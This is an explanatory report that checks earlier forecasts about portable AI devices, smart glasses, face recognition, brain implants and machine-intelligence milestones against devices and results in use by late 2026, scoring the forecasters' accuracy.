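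The wearable devices would measure things like drug levels and signs of cancer in the blood, so they would be portable but not assistants. The robotic equipment would help people think, but people might not be able to carry it.

The size of these gaps is uncertain. According to MEXT, Japan's science ministry, respondents chose a period for technological realisation, such as 2026–2030 or 2031–2035, rather than a single year. A date of 2028 must therefore be an estimate from within a five-year period. If the question about social realisation used the same periods, a gap of two or three years is shorter than the periods respondents chose from.

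The panel was large and fairly stable. NISTEP's preliminary report, *第11回科学技術予測調査 デルファイ調査結果速報* (2019), gives 6,697 respondents in the first round and 5,352 in the second. The number fell by a fifth, compared with two fifths in the 1993 Delphi on population and the environment.

### Using AI for answers, company and work

Other surveys forecast how people will use AI without specifying the device. Skulimowski (2021), in *Visions of a Future Research Workplace Arising from Recent Foresight Exercises*, reports a Delphi survey conducted in 2012 and 2013 and later updated, in which 43 to 48 people answered each question. One question asked what share of all their problems and queries, including translations, spelling and finding objects in pictures, people with internet access would try to solve online. The median forecast was 55% for 2020, 65% for 2025 and 75% for 2030. This covers the part of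 the 2007 scenario in which people get information on the spot, but it also includes queries made on a large computer at a desk.

The panel was more cautious about how good the answers would be. Its median forecast was that advanced expert systems would handle 30% of problems and queries better than human experts by 2025, and 40% by 2030. Skulimowski also discusses brain–computer interfaces and has great hopes for them, including wearable ones that read the brain's electrical signals without surgery. He gives no dates for these interfaces in the chapter, so their timing can't be compared with that of the brain chips in the Millennium Project's scenario.

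The nearest current equivalents are two forecasts from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expected 15% of American adults to use AI at least once a day for companionship, emotional support, social interaction or a simulated relationship by 2030. The figure was 6% at the time of the survey, and the median forecast for 2040 was 30%. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10%.

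The experts forecast 18% for work hours after seeing a starting figure of 2% from an early version of a study. A later version gave a range whose midpoint, 4.1%, is a better estimate. The forecast is nine times the figure they saw and a little over four times the later one. If the experts were thinking mainly about how fast use would grow, they might have forecast more than 18% had they seen the corrected figure.

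Neither question is about which device people use. Much AI-assisted work happens at a desk, and people can confide in a chatbot on a laptop as well as on a phone. The 15% also isn't an upper limit on the use of portable AI, because plenty of people might ask an earpiece for directions every day without wanting companionship from it.

### What could help or hinder these devices

Falling prices are the clearest driver in these sources. The 2008 scenario about phones assumed "a relatively low price", and World Economic Forum staff and advisers pointed out in *Deep Shift* that some smartphones already cost less than 50 dollars. They also expected devices to keep getting smaller and more powerful. On demand, they quote a survey by the consultancy Accenture in which 12% of consumers intended to buy a smartwatch within a year and 41% within five years. People find it easy to say they will buy something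 in five years, so the 12% is probably the better guide to demand at the time.

Privacy is the most common objection. *Deep Shift* lists possible surveillance as a drawback of both connected clothes and implants. The earbud in the 2007 scenario recognises people and looks up their personal data. *Deep Shift* lists this ability as a benefit of implants, but for clothes it lists it among effects that could be good or bad. These lists don't show how many respondents held each view.

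One topic in NISTEP's survey was a medical database that would collect genetic information, health records and data from wearable sensors. Of the respondents, 56% thought making it technically possible would require work on ethical, legal and social issues, and 64% thought bringing it into use would. Similarly, in each of the ten topics where respondents most often wanted legislation, more of them wanted it for social realisation than for technological realisation. This is some evidence that the dates of technological and social realisation depend on different obstacles.

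Interest in wearable health monitors seems to have peaked in Japan, while concern about security has grown. 小岩井 (2026), a Japanese science journalist, reports that the monitors ranked first for importance in a 2021 follow-up about the future of technology after the pandemic. They aren't in the top five of NISTEP's twelfth survey, published in March 2026. Technology to keep intruders out of infrastructure, cars and personal connected devices ranks fourth in that survey, and its score rose from 1.39 to 1.85 out of 2.

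People may also find the devices annoying or embarrassing. The 2008 scenario about speech assumed that the public had got used to people dictating aloud, but still provided a silent keyboard for when they preferred not to speak. In a comment on Wood's post, Martin Budden predicted that phones wouldn't become true personal assistants within the decade. He thought assistants failed by interrupting people with unwanted help and by silently doing the wrong thing. His word processor had once "corrected" a correct Swedish word. Another commenter, John Pagonis, had tried to build a phone assistant and found that the problem was the phone's other programs, which didn't share enough information about what the user was doing, rather than the AI.

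Battery life gets little attention. *Deep Shift* doesn't list it among the drawbacks of connected glasses or clothes, although glasses have little room for a battery and people would want to wear them all day. NISTEP's panel considered batteries in general and expected one that stores at least a kilowatt-hour per kilogram to be technically possible in 2030 and in use in 2032, a year after the wearable health monitors.

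## Portable AI forecasts compared with devices in use

The Millennium Project's panel judged a description of 2030, so in late 2026 the statement about portable AI still has more than three years to come true. In the table, "not met" means not met yet. The verdicts apply to the whole world.

| Prediction for 2030 | Verdict in late 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Most people carry a tiny computer | Met | 56% of the world's population goes online with their own smartphone |
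| It holds extensive personal memories | Partly met | Phones store photos and messages, but few devices record daily life |
| It talks with its owner in human fashion | Partly met | The software exists, but most people don't use it |
| It recognises faces and whispers names | Not met | It works in demonstrations and in aids for blind people, but hardly anyone carries it |
| It takes part in personal decisions and supplies information on the spot | Partly met | Assistants answer questions well but are less reliable at errands |
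| Some people have nanobots, brain chips or tiny transceivers in their clothing | Partly met | Some people have brain implants, but nobody has nanobots that improve the mind |

### Owning a phone and talking to it

The first verdict counts a smartphone as a tiny computer, which it is by the standards of 2007. Newsbeast's *Mobile internet* (2026), a Greek news report on the annual study by the mobile operators' trade association, the GSMA, says 4.6 billion people went online with their own smartphone at the end of 2025. Another 650 million used the mobile internet only on borrowed or shared devices, so they don't count as carrying one. Smartphone ownership probably passed half the world's population several years ago, since GSMA (2023) put it at 54%.

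These percentages include babies, so the share among adults is higher. Even in low- and middle-income countries, 74% of men and 65% of women use mobile internet, according to TelecomLead's *GSMA Report*. In the United States, 91% of adults own a smartphone, according to a Pew Research Center figure cited in Expanded Ramblings' *mobile statistics report 2026* (2026). The report also gives 97% for adults under 50 and 78% for those aged 65 and over.

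Far fewer people talk to an AI assistant. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users of ChatGPT in September 2026, or about 15% of the world's population. Some of them only type at a desk, so the number who talk to ChatGPT on a phone must be smaller. Other companies' assistants add more people, but adding up the companies' totals would count many people more than once, because many use two or three assistants.

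Whether portable AI is widespread therefore depends on which people count and what they have to do with it.

| Reading of "most people" have a computer that talks with them | Rich countries | World |
|---|---|---|
| They own a phone that can run a conversational assistant | Met | Partly met |
| They talk with the assistant every day | Partly met | Not met |

The worldwide verdict on ownership is only "partly met" because the majority is so small. If more than about one in nine smartphone owners had a phone too old for a good assistant, or spoke a language that the assistant handled badly, fewer than half of the world's people would qualify. Daily use is far short of a majority, which would require about 4.1 billion people. Even if all of ChatGPT's weekly users talked to it every day, other assistants would need 2.9 billion daily users who don't use ChatGPT. In rich countries many people use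 an assistant every day, but there is no good evidence that most adults do.

Cost is the main reason the world figure isn't higher. At the end of 2025, a basic internet phone cost the poorest fifth of people in low- and middle-income countries 44% of a month's income, and 76% in sub-Saharan Africa, according to GSMA (2026). The association estimated that a 30-dollar smartphone could have been affordable for almost 1.6 billion people who have network coverage but don't use it. Phone makers can no longer reach that price because AI data centres are competing with them for memory chips. By early 2026, memory cost more than twice as much as in the third quarter of 2025, and its price rose another 80–90% in the spring, to at least 3.6 times the 2025 level. The GSMA represents companies that profit when more people buy phones, but a forecast it cites of a record fall in smartphone shipments supports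 its account.

The 2007 panel worried that people who could afford new technology early would gain an advantage over everyone else. It didn't foresee that building AI for these early buyers could make phones more expensive for other people.

### What the device remembers and decides

An ordinary phone already holds years of photos, messages and locations, and since April 2025 ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's past conversations. Someone who mentioned a nut allergy in March may therefore get a nut-free recipe in June without mentioning it again.

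But the software remembers only what people tell it. To remind its owner of a pilot from a party three years ago, the device in the 2007 scenario must have recorded the party. A few companies have tried this kind of recording. The start-up Limitless sold a pendant that recorded and transcribed conversations, until Meta bought the company in December 2025. Meta has also been testing "super sensing", which keeps the cameras and sensors in its smart glasses running and helps wearers remember what they came across during the day, according to Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses* (2026). Continuous recording drains the battery and captures people who never agreed to it, so it is harder to sell than a memory of typed chats.

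The scenario's prediction of information on the spot has come closest to being fully met. A person in a foreign supermarket can point a phone at a label and ask whether the food contains milk. The claim that the machine "participates" in decisions is vaguer. Advice about a job offer would satisfy it, and people often ask chatbots for such advice.

Assistants that act on a decision are less dependable. PYMNTS's *Meta Faces Lawsuit Over Smart Glasses Facial Recognition* (2026) describes the outlet's earlier test of Meta's Muse assistant, which struggled to buy toilet paper because it first needed connections to several other services. The test covered only three errands in the product's first days, so it is weak evidence about assistants in general. But the problem resembles the complaint of the developer who found in 2010 that the hard part of building a phone assistant was getting other programs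 to work with it.

### Computing on the device and over the network

Most portable AI in 2026 divides the work between several machines. For example, when someone wearing smart glasses says a wake word, a very small program on the glasses detects it. The glasses then send the sound to a phone over a short-range radio link. The phone may handle a simple request, such as setting a timer, itself. For a harder one, it sends the words, and perhaps a picture, to a data centre, where a large model writes an answer. The phone passes the answer back to the glasses, which play it aloud.

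Memory is the clearest reason for this arrangement. A language model consists of numbers called parameters, and the device has to hold them all in memory to run the model quickly:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Apple's model for iPhones has about 3 billion parameters. At 4 bits each, they take up 1.5 gigabytes, which fits on a phone with 8 gigabytes of memory and leaves room for other programs. A model with a trillion parameters, a size that several companies have reached, would need 500 gigabytes.

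Large models would also be slow on a phone. A simple model has to read all its parameters from memory to produce each short piece of a word. If a phone reads 60 gigabytes a second, the small model can produce at most 40 pieces a second, which is faster than anyone talks. The large one would take more than eight seconds for each piece, even if it fitted in memory. Designs that use only some of their parameters at a time are faster, but they still have to store the rest. Running the model in a data centre avoids both problems, but it adds a network delay, usually well under a second, and doesn't work without a signal.

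The battery matters most in small devices. If a pair of glasses had a one-watt-hour battery and running a model took two watts, the battery would be flat in half an hour, and the wearer would have two watts of heat next to the temple. Sending the work to a phone or a data centre saves most of that energy, although the radio uses some.

Running a small model on the phone helps privacy, because a recording that never leaves the phone can't leak from a company's servers. Apple's live translation for AirPods, which was released in September 2025, does this. The earbuds pick up the other person's speech, the iPhone translates it using languages the owner has already downloaded, and the earbuds play the result. Translation suits a small model because the task is narrow. Questions about medicine or law need much more stored knowledge, so they usually go to a data centre.

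The Millennium Project had instead expected the portable device itself to have "the processing power of the human brain". Whether phones are close depends on how much computing the brain does, which nobody knows. In a 2020 study for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith thought that 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, but considered figures from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible. The AI processors in recent expensive phones manage roughly 4 × 10¹³ simple operations a second. They already exceed his lowest figure but are about 25 times too slow for his central one, which they would reach in the mid-2030s if their speed doubled every two years.

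The prediction about processing power therefore wasn't absurd, but it mattered less than expected. People got conversational assistants before their phones had close to a brain's processing power, because the phones could use remote computers over the network. Even with enough processing power, energy would have been a problem. The brain uses about 20 watts, which would empty a typical 15-watt-hour phone battery in 45 minutes.

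### Why glasses don't whisper names

The earbud in the 2007 scenario identifies people by their faces, so it needs a camera as well as a speaker. Smart glasses have both, and the technology to identify people with them already exists. MacRumors' *Meta Plans 'Name Tag' Facial Recognition for Ray-Ban Smart Glasses* (2026) recounts that in 2024 two Harvard students connected Meta's Ray-Ban glasses to PimEyes, a face search engine, and identified strangers on the Boston subway. An Israeli company, OrCam, had already sold a small camera for blind people that clips to a pair of glasses and speaks the names of people whose faces the owner has stored.

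Meta has repeatedly come close to selling this feature. It considered face recognition for its first Ray-Ban glasses in 2021 but dropped the idea because of technical problems and ethical doubts. By early 2025 it was discussing a feature called Name Tag, and an internal document proposed launching it in "a dynamic political environment" when civil liberties groups would be busy with other issues. In June 2026, the magazine *WIRED* found inactive code for Name Tag in the glasses' phone app. Parts of the code had been there since January (Horne, 2026, *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*). Meta removed it a day after the magazine's report, when it was on 50 million phones (Constantin, 2026, *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*).

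The code would have turned each face the camera captured into a faceprint, a list of numbers describing the face, and compared it with faceprints stored on the wearer's phone. A close match would have given the person's name. Biometric Update's *Meta sued over alleged facial recognition training for smart glasses* adds that *WIRED* found the system was designed to fetch those stored faceprints from Meta's servers. Matching on the phone therefore wouldn't have kept the whole process private. Meta's spokesman said the company was not building a central face database.

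The number of stored faces affects both accuracy and privacy. If the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons, checking a stranger against 500 of the wearer's acquaintances has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of producing a false name. Checking the same stranger against a billion faces would produce about 1,000 wrong matches. Meta was reportedly considering letting the glasses recognise only the wearer's contacts on its platforms and perhaps people with public accounts.

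Recognising only acquaintances would be enough for the scene with the pilot, but the device would still need to have made a faceprint of him at the party, and privacy law makes that difficult. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to get a person's written consent before it collects a scan of their face. The wearer can consent when setting up the glasses, but the pilot can't, because he may not know that the glasses have a camera. European data protection law forbids using face data to identify people unless they have explicitly consented or a narrow exception applies. Since February 2025, the European Union has also banned building face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet.

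The Illinois law lets individuals sue for damages of 1,000 dollars for a negligent violation and 5,000 for a deliberate or reckless one, so storing the faces of a million residents without consent could cost a company at least a billion dollars. Meta paid 650 million dollars to settle an Illinois case about tagging faces in Facebook photos, and in 2024 it agreed to pay Texas 1.4 billion dollars in a similar case.

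In September 2026, two families sued Meta in Illinois over Name Tag, a face recognition feature that no customer had used. They allege that Meta made faceprints from Facebook and Instagram photos to build it. PetaPixel's *Meta Hit With Class-Action Lawsuit For Allegedly Using Instagram Photos* (2026) quotes Meta's reply that the suit is without merit, that nothing has shipped and that the company has made no final decision. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. If the families are right about the law, a company could be liable for developing face recognition and not just for selling it.

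Public hostility is another reason for caution. Critics have nicknamed the devices "pervert glasses", and some owners have physically disabled the light that warns others when the camera is recording. At least one successful manufacturer, Even Realities, makes glasses without a camera, so they can't recognise faces.

This verdict could change faster than the others because Meta could add face recognition to millions of existing glasses with a software update. But only people who own such glasses would get the feature, and they are still a tiny minority.

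### Pins that failed and glasses that sell

Humane's AI Pin, the best-known attempt to replace the phone, was a small computer that attached to clothing, answered spoken questions and projected text onto the wearer's palm. It went on sale in the United States in April 2024 for 699 dollars, plus 24 dollars a month for a connection. Reviewers found it slow and unreliable, and nearly everyone who could afford one already had a phone that did the same things better. In February 2025, HP agreed to buy most of Humane's assets for 116 million dollars. Ten days later Humane shut down its servers, and the pins lost nearly all their functions. A device that ran its own AI, like the one the Millennium Project imagined, would have kept working without the servers.

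Smart glasses have sold much better, perhaps because people can also use them as ordinary glasses. EssilorLuxottica, which makes Meta's, sold more than seven million in 2025. According to the research firm Omdia (2026), all manufacturers shipped 4.2 million AI glasses in the first half of 2026, 127% more than a year earlier. Meta accounted for 3.4 million of them, and the second-largest manufacturer, Even Realities, for 102,000.

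Research firms disagree about how fast the market is growing. Tang (2026), in *Global AI Glasses Shipments Surge 263% YoY in H1 2026*, gives growth of 263% for the same six months, about twice Omdia's 127%. Because sales started so low, a small difference in what counts as AI glasses has a large effect on the percentage. If the 2026 total were 4.2 million, growth of 127% would imply 1.85 million a year earlier, and growth of 263% would imply 1.16 million. A third firm, IDC, uses the broader category of smart eyewear and counted 3.5 million shipments in the second quarter alone, up 35% (TechNode, *Global smart eyewear shipments grow 35.3% in Q2*, 2026).

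Growth has also been uneven. IDC recorded its first decline in China in that quarter. 观点网's *CINNO·XResearch：三季度国内消费级AI/AR设备销量24.0万台 同比增长10%* (2026) reports that Chinese sales of AI glasses and augmented reality devices grew only 10% from a year earlier in the third quarter, compared with 108% in the first. Sales of AI glasses without a display fell, while sales of all-in-one glasses with a display more than doubled.

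AI glasses without a display made up 96% of the market in the first half of 2026. They are cheaper and lighter than those with one, according to FutureFive's *Meta dominates AI glasses market as shipments surge 263%* (2026), and can still take photos, play sound and answer questions. Several Chinese companies, including Rokid, Alibaba and INMO, sell glasses that also show text or pictures. Apple reportedly planned to launch its own glasses by the end of 2026, with cameras, spoken translation and directions but no augmented reality.

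Even by a generous estimate of 25 million pairs in use, there is only one pair of smart glasses for every 325 people worldwide. Most people who use portable AI will use it on a phone for the foreseeable future.

### Brain implants

The scenario requires only that "some individuals" have brain chips, nanobots or transceivers, so a few people would be enough. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, first implanted its device in a person in January 2024 and had done so in 12 people by September 2025. The patients, who have severe paralysis, move a cursor by imagining the movement.

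If any electronic device in the brain counts, though, the prediction was already true when the panel answered. Surgeons have used deep brain stimulators, which reduce tremor with electrical pulses, since the 1990s, and well over 100,000 people have received one. The panel presumably meant something more ambitious, because the statement describes people as "technologically augmented". Neuralink's patients regain part of an ability they lost to illness or injury. No healthy person has bought an implant to think faster or remember more, and no nanobots improve thinking or memory either.

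### The tipping points for 2025

Every forecast in the World Economic Forum's 2015 survey can be checked, because respondents said whether they expected each change by 2025. All five forecasts related to portable AI were wrong.

| Tipping point | Respondents who expected it by 2025 | Situation at the end of 2025 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of people wear clothes connected to the internet | 91.2% | Very rare, unless watches count | Not met |
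| 10% of reading glasses are connected to the internet | 85.5% | Far below 1% | Not met |
| First implantable mobile phone on sale | 81.7% | None on sale | Not met |
| 90% of the population use smartphones | 80.7% | 56% online with their own smartphone | Not met |
| 90% of people have unlimited free storage | 91.0% | Free plans have limits, and a third of people don't use mobile internet | Not met |

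The result for glasses doesn't depend on exact sales figures. The world has many times 250 million pairs of reading glasses, so 25 million connected pairs would be well under 10% of them.

Smartphones are the item for which the choice of population matters most. More than 90% of American adults own one, so a respondent thinking of customers in rich countries would have been about right. For the whole world to reach 90%, another 2.7 billion people would have to start using one. About 200 million did so in 2025, down from 250 million in 2024, and even at the 2025 rate the world wouldn't reach 90% until about 2039.

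Free storage has become less available, contrary to what respondents expected. Google offered unlimited free storage for compressed photos when the Forum published its survey, but ended the offer in 2021. Respondents correctly expected storage to become cheaper, but they seem to have assumed that companies would therefore keep giving it away.

Clothes are the only item that could reasonably be judged differently. If watches and wristbands count, about 810 million people would have to wear one to reach 10% of the world's population. Omdia (2026) expects manufacturers to ship 204 million in 2026, slightly fewer than in 2025. Four years of sales would be just enough if every buyer owned only one and still wore it, which is unlikely because people replace their watches or stop wearing them. The Forum quoted a Gartner forecast of 514 million sales a year by about 2020, which is more than twice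 the number shipped in 2025.

Someone in 2015 could easily have used the shares in the table as probabilities, which would have given an average Brier score of 0.74, much worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Counting watches as clothes would improve the score only to 0.58. Five related items are a small sample, and the same optimism about consumer technology could have caused all five errors. But the respondents made these errors even though they worked largely in the industry they were forecasting.

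The experts in Elon University's 2008 survey were more accurate on a simpler question. Most agreed that the mobile phone would be the main way to connect to the internet in 2020. By 2025, mobile made up 84% of the world's broadband connections, and in poorer countries a phone is often the only connection people have. For that forecast to come true, a useful product had to become cheap. The Forum's respondents also expected people to connect their clothes, glasses and bodies to the internet, when a phone already gave them most of the benefit.

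## Machine intelligence forecasts compared with measured progress

In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, researchers forecast when machines would be able to do 32 tasks and several occupations, as well as when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive. Some of those dates have now passed. The table lists six of the milestones and the year by which the combined forecast of Grace and colleagues gave each a 50% chance of being reached.

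| Milestone | Forecast | Criterion | Situation in late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 2024 | As good as a fluent but untrained bilingual, for most kinds of text and most popular languages | Language models do this | Met, but the year is unclear |
| High-school history essay | 2026 | Would get high grades and pass plagiarism detectors | Chatbots have written such essays since about 2023 | Met early |
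| Truck driver | 2027 | Machines could be built to do the job better and more cheaply | Driverless trucks carry freight on selected routes | Not met, still open |
| Retail salesperson | 2031 | The same | Machines take payments and answer questions, but shops still need staff | Not met, still open |
| Bestselling book | 2049 | Good enough to reach the *New York Times* list | Models can write a whole novel | Too vague to judge |
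| Surgeon | 2053 | Better and cheaper, as for truck drivers | Robots have done parts of operations on animal organs unaided | Not met, still open |

The translation verdict is fairly safe because the machine only has to match someone who speaks both languages but has never learned to translate. Researchers usually compare machines with professional translators, so it's hard to say whether machines met this lower standard before or after 2024.

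Levermore (2023), who scored all 32 tasks in a post for AI Impacts, decided that machines couldn't yet do the essay task in February 2023, but Alexander decided in *Through a Glass Darkly* later that year that they could. The criterion does little to settle the disagreement, because a plagiarism detector looks for copied passages, while many schools now also use software that looks for signs of machine writing, and an essay can pass one and fail the other.

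Alexander thought the essay milestone was reached in 2023, and he was impressed that the 2016 respondents had given that year. But 2023 was the median answer to the fixed-probability question alone. The combined forecast, which includes the fixed-year answers, was 2026, three years too late by his dating.

Driverless trucks began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston in 2025. Highway driving between depots is the easiest part of a truck driver's job, which also includes reversing into loading bays, securing loads and dealing with breakdowns. The forecast was about whether machines *could* be built to do all this, so having no driverless trucks at the end of 2027 wouldn't quite prove it wrong.

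The bestseller criterion is an imperfect test of writing ability because the *New York Times* list measures sales, which also depend on the author's name and the publisher's advertising. A model may already have written most of a book on the list without readers knowing.

The 2023 survey added seven tasks, and Grace and colleagues reported at least a 50% chance that AI could do two of them by 2028. One was to build a website that handles payments, working from a set of specifications without further human help. The other was to download an open language model and improve its score on a chosen test. Coding systems can now do both, so these forecasts were probably a little late. The website is the more doubtful case because its payment system must be secure, and a site can work for months before anyone finds a security flaw.

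### Scoring all 32 tasks

Levermore counted 10 of the 32 tasks as done by February 2023 and estimated that the respondents' probabilities implied about nine. Their average Brier score was 0.21, which he considered fairly good.

The survey defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year, so Levermore looked at forecasts for the first five and a half years and allowed one more year for the work. He rounded each forecast down to the highest probability that respondents had given for a date within those five and a half years. For example, they gave a 10% chance within 3 years and a 50% chance within 10 that a machine would write good Python code for simple algorithms, so he counted this forecast as 10%.

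His published verdicts make it possible to see where the score comes from.

| Forecast after rounding | Tasks | Done | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 = 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 7 × 0.25 = 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| All | 32 | 10 | 6.80 |

The score is 6.80 divided by 32, or 0.21. Most of the total comes from six tasks that machines did despite a rounded forecast of 10%, and the respondents' actual forecasts for those tasks were higher. If the 20 tasks with forecasts between 10% and 50% are all assigned 25%, and the four with forecasts below 10% are assigned 5%, the score improves to about 0.19.

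That is only slightly better than ignorance. Someone who guessed that about nine tasks would happen, had no idea which, and so gave every task a 28% chance would have scored

(10/32) × (0.28 − 1)² + (22/32) × (0.28 − 0)² ≈ 0.22

The respondents were good at judging how much would happen but not much good at judging what.

Levermore's own comparisons are more favorable to the experts. If they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, they would have scored 0.26 or 0.27 (he gives both figures), and if they had expected every task 1.5 times sooner, 0.29. Shuffling the dates among the tasks at random gave a score of 0.31, but he did this only once, and a shuffled forecast is worse than having no opinion because it attaches confident predictions to the wrong tasks.

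Machines learned to write text and code sooner than respondents expected, but were slower than expected to master games and physical tasks. The median respondent expected a machine to beat the best players of *Angry Birds*, a game about knocking down towers with a catapult, by 2020, and gave a 90% chance of it happening by 2022. It hadn't happened when Levermore and Alexander checked. Perhaps the game is harder than it looks, or no well-funded laboratory cared enough to try. Respondents were told to ignore whether a laboratory would choose to do a task, but someone checking the forecasts later can see only what laboratories chose to do.

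### Why the 2022 forecasts look worse

Alexander found that the 2016 respondents had predicted six tasks too early and six too late, with no clear bias. The 2022 respondents did much worse. By his count, machines achieved nine tasks before the respondents' median dates and none after. Eight of the nine came so early that respondents had given them less than a 10% chance of being achieved by then.

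The absence of late tasks is not evidence that the forecasts were accurate, because Alexander was writing in 2023 and the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024. The eight early tasks, however, are evidence of poor calibration. If respondents had been well calibrated, only about three of the 32 tasks would have happened before their 10% dates, even once all those dates had passed.

Three of the nine had already happened when the survey went out. A program called Pluribus had beaten leading poker players in 2019, but respondents expected AI to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. Some may have assumed that nobody would ask about something already done. That doesn't explain their forecasts for the five tasks that, according to Alexander's judges, ChatGPT completed about three months after the survey closed. Respondents had expected those to take between four and ten years.

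Alexander's verdicts aren't entirely consistent either. His table for the 2016 survey counts 11 tasks as done, including making a video of a scene from a new angle and transcribing speech in a noisy room, but his table for 2022 counts those two as not done.

He suggests that respondents choose a number of years from the present rather than a calendar date. They say a moderately hard-sounding task is "five to ten years away" whenever they are asked, because that answer sounds hopeful without being reckless. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the forecast date would have stayed the same if respondents had only a date in mind, and moved six years later if they had only a number of years in mind. For the median task, it moved three years. On this account, the 2016 respondents were partly lucky, since a fixed number of years will be right if the survey happens to be taken that long before the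 task is achieved.

### The tournament's forecasts for 2025

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants assigned in 2022 to the AI outcomes that later occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
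| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad is an annual contest for the world's best school pupils. Because AI did reach the gold-medal standard, the outcome is 1, and the Brier scores are

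superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95

experts: (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84

Both scores are close to the worst possible. The superforecasters scored 0.12 worse than the experts, but would have scored better by less than 0.01 if AI had fallen short.

One such miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting, because events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 tries, but four misses in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance. If the four outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 3 in 100,000 by the superforecasters' figures. They weren't independent, because the same improvement in language models lay behind all of them, but the chance of all four still couldn't be higher than the 2.3% for the Olympiad.

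### Specialists and other forecasters

Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate, although the table suggests that specialists understood AI better than superforecasters did. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce.

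Experts expected more progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate. Experts expected clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.60 million tonnes that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts' smaller errors on AI may therefore partly reflect optimism about the technology they knew best, rather than skill at predicting it.

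Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everybody's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still didn't beat extending the trend.

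In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018), a specialist, reports that his AI forecasts for 2017 had a Brier score of 0.22, a little better than the 0.25 he would have scored by answering 50% every time. He did best in areas he knew well and where he could extend a numerical trend. He did worse when he relied on a few enthusiastic experts or on a feeling that part of the field was "hot".

AI may also be harder to predict than other subjects. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple formula based on how often similar events had happened before, by 1.25 points on all questions but only 0.88 on the AI questions. The margin may also be smaller on AI because Metaculus asked harder questions about it.

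In the XPT, accuracy on the 38 short-run questions had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of long-term risks, so readers can't use it to decide whose long-term forecasts to trust. More XPT questions come due in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom has affirmed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists.

### Short-run forecasts from the standing panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) made its forecasts after its members had seen ChatGPT and its successors, but some were still too low. Its experts expected the best score in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of programming-contest problems, to be 14%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of the test's problems. The size of the error is uncertain because the sets differ in difficulty.

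According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the panel's median expert expected the length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time to rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours during 2026 and to reach 8 hours by 2030. The experts therefore expected the figure to more than double in eight months, then to take about three years to double again. Anthropic's Mythos model achieved most of the rise forecast for 2026 within weeks.

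If task length kept growing fourfold a year from Mythos's 3.1 hours, the lower end of the range that one LEAP expert had cited in 2025, it would pass 8 hours in early 2027:

ln(8/3.1) / ln 4 ≈ 0.7 years after May 2026

The median superforecaster gave 2028, an earlier date than the experts gave, and the median member of the public gave 2037. All three dates imply a slowdown. The panellists may have good reasons to expect one, but their forecasts depend on a change that hadn't yet appeared in the measurements.

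### Mathematics

The 2016 survey's least accurate forecasts were those for mathematics. The combined forecast for matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard exam for North American undergraduates, was 2050. By 2022 the median date had moved to 2027. Later results leave little doubt that AI systems are ready for the Putnam, although a gold medal at the Olympiad doesn't prove it, because the Putnam covers university mathematics. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, the best AI score was about 5% in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports a score of 97.6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the organisers corrected many faulty problems in between, but faulty problems can't explain a rise of that size.

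A second milestone was routinely devising and proving theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals. The 2016 forecast for this was 2059. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it hadn't released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Many include proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. This check shows that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem is interesting or that its formal version matches the question mathematicians were asking. OpenAI warns that the manuscripts without Lean proofs could contain errors. Top journals often take more than a year to referee a paper, so it's too early for a verdict, but 2059 already looks very late.

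The 2023 survey also included a question about AI solving a famous open problem with no human help, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of these seven problems in 2000. LEAP's experts answered an easier question, giving AI a 60% chance of at least helping substantially with one of the seven by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed a result on one of them, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow.

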